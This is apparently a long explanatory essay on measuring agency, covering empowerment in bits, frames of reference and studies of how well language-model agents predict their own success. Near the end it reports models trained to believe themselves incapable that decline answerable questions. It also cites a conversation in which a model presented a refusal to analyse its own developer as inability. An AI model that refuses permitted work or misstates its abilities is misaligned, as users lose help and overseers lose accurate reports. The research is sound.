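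Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, show that when every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Rosa's ten jars would give her log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. This measure ranks menus as counting does, except that jars she can't tell apart count only once. Liljeholm's instrumental divergence, which gave the passive dog 1 bit, is the same mutual information when the agent chooses each of two acts equally often.

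Results that an agent can't perceive don't add to its empowerment. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but if you never perceive any effect of this, it doesn't raise your empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately avoid what they call a "god's eye view" of the agent's influence.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper, illustrates this with an agent on a grid that can step in four directions or stay put. In five moves it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. A nearby box that it can push and see raises its empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can then tell apart different combinations of its own position and the box's. If it can push the box but not see it, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits.

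So the original measure depends on the agent's sensors but not on its beliefs. An agent that sees the box gets the higher score even if it doesn't know that pushing the box will move it.

### Whose probabilities go into the formula

The probabilities p(s | a) can come from the world or from the agent's beliefs about it. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the first result objective empowerment and the second subjective empowerment. For the robot with two buttons, they can differ in either direction:

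| What the robot believes | How the buttons work | Subjective empowerment | Objective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| each lights a different lamp | both light the red lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| both light the red lamp | each lights a different lamp | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| left lights red, right lights green | left lights green, right lights red | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Salge and colleagues treat a figure based on the agent's own model as the agent's estimate of its empowerment, which can be wrong if the model is poor. On this view, a robot that wrongly thinks it controls two lamps has no control over them and overestimates its control by 1 bit. This seems right if we want to know how much the robot can affect the lamps, but we need the subjective figure to predict whether it will choose carefully which button to press.

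Wilson and colleagues point out that subjective empowerment gets closer to objective empowerment as the agent's beliefs become more accurate. But the two can also be equal when the agent's beliefs are wrong. The robot whose buttons work the opposite way from what it believes has 1 bit on both measures, yet whenever it wants the red lamp it lights the green one. Empowerment depends on how well the results distinguish the actions, so swapping the two results doesn't change it.

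Wilson and colleagues would ideally measure "true empowerment", which is what the agent can actually do given its errors and its goals. This is close to effective ability, but they have no procedure for calculating it. The robot with the reversed buttons shows why a measure in bits may not be enough. Its wishes and the lamps correspond perfectly, but in reverse, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit even though the robot always fails.

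Wilson and colleagues also distinguish potential from actual empowerment. Potential empowerment assumes the agent is free to choose any action, as the original formula does. Actual empowerment takes the agent's preferences into account. In an example they credit to Polani, a footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment over where it goes next. If he is standing in front of an open goal and wants to score, he will kick it into the goal, so his actual empowerment is much lower.

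*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses a similar quantity, "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information between a person's next action and a future state, given how that person actually behaves. It can't exceed the uncertainty about what she will do next. If she is writing a sentence and the rest of it is completely predictable, her effective empowerment over it is zero, so an assistant can finish it for her without reducing her influence by this measure.

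Effective empowerment is very different from effective ability. The footballer in front of the goal has a high effective ability to score because he is almost certain to do what he wants, but his actual and effective empowerment are low because everyone knows what he will do.

### One bit at the start

Wilson and colleagues apply these ideas to an agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm ends in cheese and the other in an electric shock, and each arrangement is equally likely. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue, which shows an arrow pointing towards the cheese. If it enters an arm, it is trapped there and keeps observing what it found, whatever it does afterwards.

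The agent follows active inference, a theory from neurobiology in which agents choose actions they expect to bring preferred observations and reduce uncertainty. This agent likes cheese and dislikes shocks. It plans only one step ahead but visits the cue first, because the arrow provides 1 bit of information about where the cheese is.

At the start, the agent expects the following observations from its three moves:

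- left: cheese or shock, each with probability 1/2
- right: cheese or shock, each with probability 1/2
- cue: left arrow or right arrow, each with probability 1/2

Going left and going right lead to the same results with the same probabilities, so they count as a single action. The next observation can show only whether the agent went to the cue or into an arm, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

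If the agent enters an arm, every further action leads to the same observation, and its empowerment drops to log₂ 1 = 0. If it visits the cue and sees a right arrow, it knows that going right leads to cheese, going left leads to a shock and staying at the cue shows the arrow again. These are three different results, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploring increases empowerment.

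These scores measure potential empowerment. An agent that always wants cheese would have an actual empowerment of 0 throughout, since it would always visit the cue and then go to the cheese. By that measure, an agent that reliably gets what it wants would have no more agency than one caught in the trap.

Wilson and colleagues call 0 bits low agency, 1 bit intermediate and 1.585 bits high. They suggest that agents at different levels need different kinds of control. Only physical constraints work at 0 bits, for instance, while at 1.585 bits people would have to influence the agent's preferences. But the same agent can go from intermediate to low or high in a single move. The score describes the agent's situation at least as much as the agent itself, so it seems a poor basis for deciding how to govern an AI system.

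The experiment also doesn't test what happens when an agent is wrong. Wilson and colleagues set its beliefs about the effects of its actions equal to the true probabilities, so subjective and objective empowerment were the same by design. We can work out two cases they could have tried. Suppose the cheese is on the right and the agent has just seen the right arrow:

- If it wrongly believes that the arrow is random, it still can't distinguish going left from going right. Its subjective empowerment is 1 bit, but its three actions really have three different results, which gives 1.585 bits.
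- If it wrongly believes that the arrow points to the shock, it expects three different results, and there are three. Both scores are 1.585 bits, and it goes left and gets a shock.

### When the cheese is already in place

Even if the agent's beliefs are accurate, its objective empowerment at the start isn't clear. Suppose a researcher has put the cheese on the right. She can predict that going right will lead to cheese, going left to a shock, and visiting the cue to a right arrow. The three moves have three different results, so by her calculation the agent already has 1.585 bits of empowerment.

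She and the agent are both correct. The agent uses the true probabilities for mazes of this kind, where the cheese is on the right half the time, and she uses those for this particular maze. If a coin toss placed the cheese only after the agent had entered an arm, there would be no location to know in advance, and she would also get 1 bit.

In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv distinguish "objective" empowerment, calculated from full information about the state of the world, from "subjective" empowerment, calculated from what the agent has sensed. Both use true probabilities but take different amounts of information into account. Wilson and colleagues use the same words to distinguish true probabilities from believed ones.

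Salge and colleagues give a general rule for the second distinction, based on a proof by the researcher Philippe Capdepuy:

empowerment with no information about the state ≤ average empowerment with some information ≤ average empowerment with full information

Nadia's safe shows how large the difference can be. Suppose she has one attempt and can see only whether the door opens. Given what she knows, each setting has a one in a million chance of opening it, so whether the door opens reveals nothing about which setting she chose, and her empowerment is 0. But if the correct combination is held fixed, one setting opens the safe and the others don't, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

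The score also depends on how far ahead we look and whether the agent can react to what it sees. Most studies use sequences of actions that the agent chooses in advance and carries out without reacting. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) instead starts from Capdepuy's version, which lets the agent respond to feedback.

If the agent has two moves and can respond to the arrow, it can visit the cue and then either follow the arrow, which always leads to cheese, or go the other way, which always leads to a shock. It can also stay at the cue and end up seeing the arrow. The agent can tell these three outcomes apart, so it has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits at the start, even though it doesn't know where the cheese is.

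| How we calculate empowerment | At the start | After entering an arm | After visiting the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move, using what the agent knows | 1 | 0 | 1.585 |
| One move, with the placement known | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Two moves, using what the agent knows and letting it react | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |

Visiting the cue therefore raises the agent's empowerment only if we look one move ahead and use what the agent knows. If we calculate with the placement known, the agent could already go straight to the cheese. If we look two moves ahead, it could already get there by way of the cue, just as Nadia could open the safe by first reading the paper in her pocket. The two-move calculation is the closest to effective ability because it includes only plans the agent can carry out with its own information.

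Empowerment also depends on what counts as a separate observation. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so the left and right arms look different whether or not it knows where the cheese is, and its empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Wilson and colleagues built a smaller maze to avoid this, and suggest counting only the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the agent and its environment together, but only once we have settled how far ahead to look and how finely to distinguish results.

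### Agency and frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency depends on choices like these. They start from four conditions for agency, based largely on *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its environment, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a further choice, which they consider arbitrary. They call the four choices together a frame of reference.

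The boundary between agent and environment is the easiest case. A person feeling her way with a stick might end at her hand or at the tip of the stick. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that if a program processes its observations before acting on them, the values of its actions will generally depend on whether we count that processing as part of the agent or part of its environment. Similarly, if the agent on the grid can't see the box but a camera on the wall can, its empowerment is 5.93 bits without the camera and may be as high as 7.79 bits if we count the camera as one of its sensors.

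Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we count as part of the system. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would behave the same way, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, most policies that a program has learned by trial and error are agents only when combined with the training process, because they no longer change once training ends.

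We can attribute goals to systems too easily. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. We need a principle for excluding meaningless goals, such as accepting a goal only if it helps us predict the system's behaviour.

Adaptation raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent in the maze always follows the arrow, going left after a left arrow and right after a right arrow. Its behaviour adapts to what it sees, but its rule never changes, so the agent doesn't adapt if only a change of rule counts as adapting.

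Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof of their claim for later work. Their examples show that current tests of agency depend on prior choices, but a better test might need fewer of them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) found that Kenton and colleagues' method could detect an agent in one version of a causal model but not in another that was essentially the same, and proposed a definition that removes this discrepancy. So at least some of the dependence came from the method rather than from agency itself.

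Barandiaran and colleagues would also reject the first step of the argument. They require an agent to define its own boundary, as a living cell does by maintaining itself. If an observer had to draw the boundary, that observer would also be an agent and would need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on without end. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, repeat this argument but treat the origin of an action as a separate problem. They add that accounts which interpret a system from outside may give different answers depending on the level of agency the observer assumes.

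The regress is a problem only if someone has to draw the boundary. A frame could be a way of dividing up the world, whether or not anyone uses it. But Barandiaran and colleagues seem right that some boundaries are less arbitrary than others. A cell's own activity marks out its boundary, while nothing about a robot and a camera on the wall determines whether they are one system or two.

### Whether relative means subjective

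In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that if agency is frame-dependent, it is a property of a perspective rather than of the system, and so not objective. If they are right, the maze might seem to support measuring agency by beliefs.

But a physical quantity can depend on a frame of reference without depending on what anyone thinks. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to a train moving at 30 metres per second, the passenger's speed relative to the ground is 31 metres per second. As *Is Thermodynamics Subjective* notes, an "observer" in special relativity is only a label for a frame of reference. Evans, in *Perspectival Objectivity*, argues that a fact can depend on a perspective and still be independent of any particular observer.

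We can test empowerment in the same way, by fixing the frame and changing only someone's beliefs. If we look one move ahead and hold the placement of the cheese fixed, the agent has 1.585 bits at the start. It would still have 1.585 bits if it thought the maze was empty, or if the researcher forgot where she had put the cheese, although she could no longer calculate the figure. Subjective empowerment fails this test because changing only the agent's beliefs about its actions can change it.

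The calculation that uses what the agent knows is harder to classify. Its result changes when the agent learns something, so it depends partly on the agent's mind. But it uses what the agent has actually observed, which the agent could be wrong about, and the true probabilities given those observations. If the agent falsely believed it had already visited the cue, its score would not rise.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a measure that depends on the observer's beliefs. They compare two descriptions of a system, one as a device that turns inputs into outputs and one as an agent pursuing a goal, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each from the system's behaviour. Two observers who watch the same object move around a grid can reach different answers if they started with different prior beliefs.

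Kagan and colleagues still have a point about frames. *Is Thermodynamics Subjective* also describes the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that a quantity is more objective the less it varies between perspectives. By that standard, the agent's score is more objective in the trap than at the start, because all three calculations give 0 for the trap but their results for the start differ. Physics also has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency. The inequality for empowerment shows only that more information about the state never lowers the average score.

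None of this changes the result for the robot that wrongly believes its buttons control two lamps. It has 0 bits whether or not we know more about the room than it does, because both buttons light the red lamp. To give it 1 bit, we would have to use its beliefs about the wiring instead of the actual wiring, which is not a change of frame. A passenger can correctly treat her train as stationary and the platform as moving, but if she thinks the train is still at the platform after it has left, she is wrong in every frame.

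## Language-model agents that misjudge their own chances

A researcher could detect the robot's mistaken belief that two lamps worked by reading its program and comparing it with the wiring. Large language models can't be checked this way, because what they learn from predicting text is stored in billions of numbers, none of which is labelled as, for example, the model's chance of fixing a bug. Researchers instead ask the model how likely it is to succeed at a task, let it try, and compare the estimate with the result.

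Many of these models now work as agents, using tools such as a command line to carry out jobs with dozens of steps. Before giving an agent a job, a user may want to know whether it will attempt the job and whether it will finish it.

### Scoring the estimates

Suppose a coding agent gives these estimates for five tasks and then attempts them all:

| Task | Stated chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
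| A | 95% | solved |
| B | 90% | failed |
| C | 85% | solved |
| D | 70% | failed |
| E | 60% | failed |

The agent estimated its chance of success at 80% on average but solved 40% of the tasks. Its overconfidence, the predicted success rate minus the actual one, was 40 percentage points.

An agent is well *calibrated* if its estimates match its success rate at every level. For example, it should solve about 30% of the tasks it gives itself a 30% chance of solving. Researchers often sort the estimates into ten bands and compare the average estimate in each band with the success rate. The calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of estimates in each band.

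*Discrimination* is how well the estimates separate the tasks the agent will solve from those it won't. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), for which *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives this formula:

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ × P(p⁺ = p⁻)

Here p⁺ is the estimate for a randomly chosen task that the agent can do, and p⁻ is the estimate for one that it can't. In the example there are six ways to pair a solved task with a failed one. The solved task has the higher estimate in five of them (the exception is C with B), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random estimates would give 0.5 and perfect ones 1.

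An agent can be well calibrated and have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If this agent lowered every estimate by 40 points, its overconfidence would disappear, but its AUROC would still be 0.83. If it estimated 40% for every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score, the average squared difference between estimate and result, reflects both measures, and lower scores are better. It is 0.34 for the original estimates, 0.18 for the lowered estimates and 0.24 for a constant 40%.

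### Nine offers of work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of solving 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning so that a model could not solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident, while the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

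The researchers then had the models play a game in which a bad estimate could cost money. A model received nine offers of work, one after another. For each, it estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1, a faulty one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The researchers showed the model all its earlier offers and results and instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

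Barkan and colleagues drew the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small changes for two models that came out later. They ran 512 trials of nine offers, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all offers were tasks the model could do. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, as would one that declined everything. A model that accepted every task it could do and declined the rest would average $4.50 per trial.

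All the models stayed overconfident, but some learned to be choosier. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose even though it had not become any better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices and made almost nothing.

For example, suppose a model estimates its chance of success at either 95% or 80% on every task. It gives 95% to three quarters of the tasks it can do and to a quarter of the tasks it can't. If it accepts everything, it breaks even. If it accepts only at 95%, it takes half the offers and succeeds at three quarters of them, which earns 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = $0.25 per offer. It earns more because it uses the differences between its estimates, though they are still just as inflated.

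### Sensible choices from bad estimates

Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the models' choices made sense given the models' own estimates. Accepting an offer, like Jane's decision to ford the creek, has an uncertain outcome. If a model aims only to maximize average profit and states an 80% chance of success, it should accept, because by that estimate the offer is worth $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60. If it actually succeeds at 40% of such tasks, it will lose an average of $0.20 per offer.

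The researchers found that each model kept quite consistently to a threshold, accepting offers above a certain estimate and declining those below it. The threshold could vary with the model's profit so far. From these thresholds they worked out how much value each model's choices placed on money. At the threshold p, accepting and declining must be equally good:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

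Here w is the profit so far and u(w) is its value. Suppose a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 80%. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4, which means that losing a dollar counts four times as heavily as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this way, which explains why a small drop in their estimates could lead them to decline many more offers.

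Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were approximately rational, and were poor because the models overestimated their chances. Part of their test is weaker than it looks. They take it as a sign of rationality that models value larger amounts of money more, but the equation guarantees this for any thresholds between 0 and 1. If a model accepts nearly every offer, its choices also fit a threshold, whatever its estimates are. Models such as Sonnet 3.5 provide better evidence, because they declined many offers, mostly those with the lower estimates.

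### Estimates during and after the work

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' estimates of their chances improve as they work on a task. They gave ten models 499 problems from real software projects, allowed 70 tool uses per problem, and asked for a new estimate after each use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and models that reasoned step by step did no better than the others.

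Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder software tasks and had a second copy of each model make the estimates. After the first copy had finished, the second reviewed its changes to the code and stated the chance that they worked:

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 points |
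| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 points |

Copies that had seen only the task and the existing code distinguished successes from failures slightly better than copies that reviewed the finished work (for Claude, an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.55). The differences were not statistically significant, but they went the same way for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

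Estimates made partway through a task were also unreliable. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its actual success rate. It fell slightly more on the tasks that Claude went on to solve. The Sonnet models in the earlier study had instead grown more confident as they worked. The direction of the change may depend on whether the working agent or a separate copy makes the estimate.

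Asking the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points. In one case, a reviewer gave a sensible-looking one-line change an 85% chance of working, but the change failed. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. For GPT, though, the new instructions lowered estimates by about the same amount on good and bad solutions, so subtracting a fixed number would have worked equally well. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on bad solutions, but with only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

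When reviewing code, the models were overconfident about other models' solutions as well as their own, and Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. So some of what looks like a false belief about their own ability may be too much trust in any code that looks right.

### Results from the end of 2026

The newest models in these two studies came out around the end of 2025. In October 2026, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested three later ones on tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, such as configuring a server. GLM-5.2 is a large model, while the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each estimated its chances from the task description alone:

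| Model | Solved at first try, easier set | Overconfidence | Solved at first try, harder set | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of solving one of the harder tasks. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

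The study also shows how much an agent's ability depends on recognising success. Qwen3.5-9B solved 42% of the easier tasks on the first try. With 32 tries per task, it solved 85% at least once, but when it had to pick its best attempt, it chose a correct one for only 54%. Nadia would know at once when her safe opened, so she would benefit fully from every extra attempt, but Qwen3.5-9B often can't tell when it has succeeded. On one task, it judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was.

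Other results from late 2026 are mostly similar. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents overestimated their own scores on average, and that more information about the task made a difference but more reasoning made almost none. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that assessed their own performance while acting in an environment. Their reports were generally overconfident, but every model's AUROC was above chance, ranging from 0.53 to 0.93.

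But overconfidence is no longer universal. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed small research experiments and estimated the probability of an event in each. Three GPT-6 models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. These forecasts were about the world as well as the agents' skill. They were also not measurably better than those of another model that read only short descriptions of the experiments.

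*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which recent models underestimated their general capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index of overall capability. They barely changed their estimates even when they could search the web and test themselves by writing code. Variengien suggests that models may form their picture of themselves mainly from text about earlier AI systems, not from their own performance. If so, a model could underestimate itself because its training text describes weaker predecessors, as a person might judge her prospects by what people like her used to achieve.

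### Training an agent to predict its own failure

If estimates are bad because nothing in training rewards good ones, developers could add such a reward. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model that acts in text-based household tasks, text adventure games and a simulated online shop. At every step it stated its confidence c that it would eventually succeed, and received a reward based on the result Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

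reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

An honest estimate gets the highest average score under this rule. If the true chance of success is 0.3, the average score is 1 − (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81) = 0.43 for stating 0.9 and 1 − (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09) = 0.79 for stating 0.3.

On recorded attempts, training raised the AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. When Hathidara trained the agent as it acted in the household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it solved as many tasks as before. Part of the improvement on recorded attempts arose because an agent that is still working after many steps is more likely to fail. In two of the three settings, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted success at least as well as the trained model. Some of the model's predictive power remained after Hathidara removed this effect.

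The trained agent had mainly learned which tasks were hard for it. It could tell from the start which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

Such training may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on other subjects it tracked how often they would give the same answer if asked repeatedly. A model that always makes the same mistake would therefore be confident in it.

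Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that training a model to assess its own ability can also change that ability. If the model becomes worse at solving problems, an estimate that was accurate before training will be too high afterwards. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each model's estimates with what it can do after training.

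Other methods predict an agent's success without asking it for a probability. *GraphACM* (2026) measures how similar an agent's actions are when it repeats a task, and reports an average AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 for stated confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate themselves in several ways after answering. The models' ratings of how much effort a task took, or of their ability to do it, usually predicted errors at least as well as their confidence ratings.

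### Models that underrate themselves

A language model can do badly by attempting too little, just as the passive dogs failed because they didn't try. In October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues, in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions came from someone who believes she is incapable in one version and from someone who believes she is capable in another. The training material contained no factual questions.

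Wu and colleagues then asked both versions factual questions and let them answer "I don't know". On questions that both could get right, the "incapable" version said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the other. Without that option, the two versions got about the same number right, so they knew about as much as each other but differed in how often they tried. The "incapable" version was also more likely to give up after hearing that an answer was wrong.

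The experiments on people's perceived control couldn't assign beliefs as directly as training a language model can. Meier and colleagues tried to raise their participants' self-efficacy, but it didn't change. With the language models, the researchers created the difference in belief through training and saw its effect on behaviour. But the training may have changed more than one belief. In one of the models, training on feelings of being worthless or unlovable also made "I don't know" more common, so general negativity could account for part of the effect in that model.

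The evidence for another kind of self-limitation is much weaker. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes a single 86-turn conversation in which a model readily analysed other companies but said it couldn't analyse its own developer. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, but doesn't claim to know its cause. One conversation isn't enough to tell whether the model had a false belief about its abilities or had been trained to avoid the subject and phrase its refusals as inability.

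### Whether a stated probability is a belief

We have so far treated a model's stated numbers as its beliefs, but a model could produce "80%" merely because people often write such numbers in similar contexts. On a functional view of belief, which Wu and colleagues adopt, a state is a belief if it functions as one. We would expect it to respond to evidence and guide action, for example, whether or not the system has any experience of believing.

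There is good evidence that an internal state guides models' actions in this way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 3's internal activity when it was more and less confident. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained less often when they added it and more often when they subtracted it.

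The number a model states is an imperfect guide to this state. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Afterwards, each model chose whether to give its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the ratings predicted this choice with how well they predicted whether the answer was right:

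gap = AUROC for the choice − AUROC for correctness

The gap had a median of 0.13 for confidence ratings in words, across eight combinations of model and question set. It was about 0.02 for a measure based on the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer, and is a poor estimate of whether the answer is correct.

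This doesn't by itself show that stated confidence isn't a belief. People act on false beliefs as well as true ones, so a person's beliefs may predict their choices better than they predict the facts. In a more informative analysis, Kumaran removed everything the confidence ratings had in common with the answer probabilities. What remained of the ratings still predicted the model's choice but barely predicted whether the answer was right. We could call this remainder a groundless belief, or a disposition to act that isn't a belief at all. Either way, an observer can use it to predict the model's choices.

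The contract game leaves a similar ambiguity. A model that accepts contracts only when it states a chance of success above 80% may be averse to losing money, or it may be indifferent to risk and act as though its "80%" meant 50%. Both explanations predict the same choices, so we can't infer the model's real credence from its choices alone. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing whether a model's answers to related questions could all come from one coherent set of credences. A model that gives itself a 70% chance of solving a task and a 60% chance of failing it would not pass.

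Accurate self-reports wouldn't show that a model can observe its own workings. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models to predict their own behaviour. In one example, a short misleading statement added to an arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, but the model predicted that its answer would stay the same. Training improved such predictions, but the results don't show that the improvement came from any special access a model has to itself. A model might predict itself well by using general knowledge of how language models behave, as an outside observer would. Such predictions would still be beliefs, since people also learn about their abilities from their results and from comparison with others.

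### Predicting attempts and predicting results

Counting an agent's objective options is little help in predicting either. A language model can print any program, so printing a correct one is open to it for every coding task, just as printing the right factors was open to the factoring program. What we need to know is how often it attempts a task and how often it then succeeds:

P(task gets done) = P(agent attempts it) × P(it succeeds, if it attempts it)

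To predict what a system will attempt, a modeller needs the system's own estimate of its chances, even if that estimate is badly wrong, and the threshold at which the system acts. In a game like Barkan and colleagues', GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B would make the same choice about the task to which both gave 88%, if they had the same threshold. If both accepted, GLM-5.2 would earn about $0.62 on average, judging by its 26 successes in 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B would probably lose its dollar. The modeller can't predict this difference from their identical estimates and needs their actual success rates, which measure effective ability, for the number of attempts they will have.

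A success rate alone does not measure what an agent can do if the agent is free to decline. Suppose two versions of a model each know the answers to 60% of a set of questions. The first says "I don't know" to 5% of the questions it could answer. The second, after training like Wu and colleagues', says it to 20% of them. The first will answer 57% of all the questions correctly and the second 48%, although both know the same number of answers.

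An agent's estimates also affect which tasks its success rate should cover. The invented model that put its chance of success at either 95% or 80% on every task could do half of the tasks on offer, but three quarters of those it accepted once it became more selective. Someone who applied its success rate on all tasks to the ones it accepted would expect it to break even, but it would make an average of $0.50 per accepted task.

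## An assistant built to preserve a person's power

A coding agent that overestimates its chances of success takes on jobs it can't do. An assistant built to keep a person powerful must also judge that person's chances of success, and it can get those wrong too.

Designers usually try to build assistants that learn what people want and help them get it. But people's preferences change, and the same behaviour often fits several preferences. Some researchers therefore propose that an AI system should protect people's ability to reach whatever goals they may have, without trying to find out their current goals. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) similarly proposes that the system's overriding objective should be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it.

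To protect this ability, the system needs a way to measure it. An assistant that measured it by the person's beliefs could succeed by persuading her that she can do more than she can. An assistant that counted everything she could bring about by some sequence of movements would treat Garnett's prisoner with the combination lock as free to leave.

### From goals to bits

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that uses both what a person believes and what would really happen. Later papers call this measure individual power.

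On this measure, a goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Mira is in the library at noon. Reaching one of those states is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, so for a given goal, the value of her situation is the probability that she reaches it, slightly reduced if it takes longer. The assistant goes through a list of goals Mira might have, without guessing which one she has, and works out how she would act on each and how often she would succeed.

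To work out how she would act, the assistant needs a model of her. With some probability she acts out of habit. Otherwise she compares her possible actions and tends to choose the ones that look better:

probability of choosing action a ∝ e^(β × Q(a))

In the model, she believes action a has probability Q(a) of succeeding, and β measures how reliably she picks the action that looks better to her. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the action that looks best.

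Q depends on Mira's beliefs. She expects other people to behave in certain ways, for instance to follow social norms, and she may be wrong. She also expects the assistant to do whatever is worst for her goal within the limits of its commitments. Heitzig and Potham include this pessimism because it gives the assistant a reason to make commitments, which let Mira plan around what it will do. They don't claim that the pessimism is realistic.

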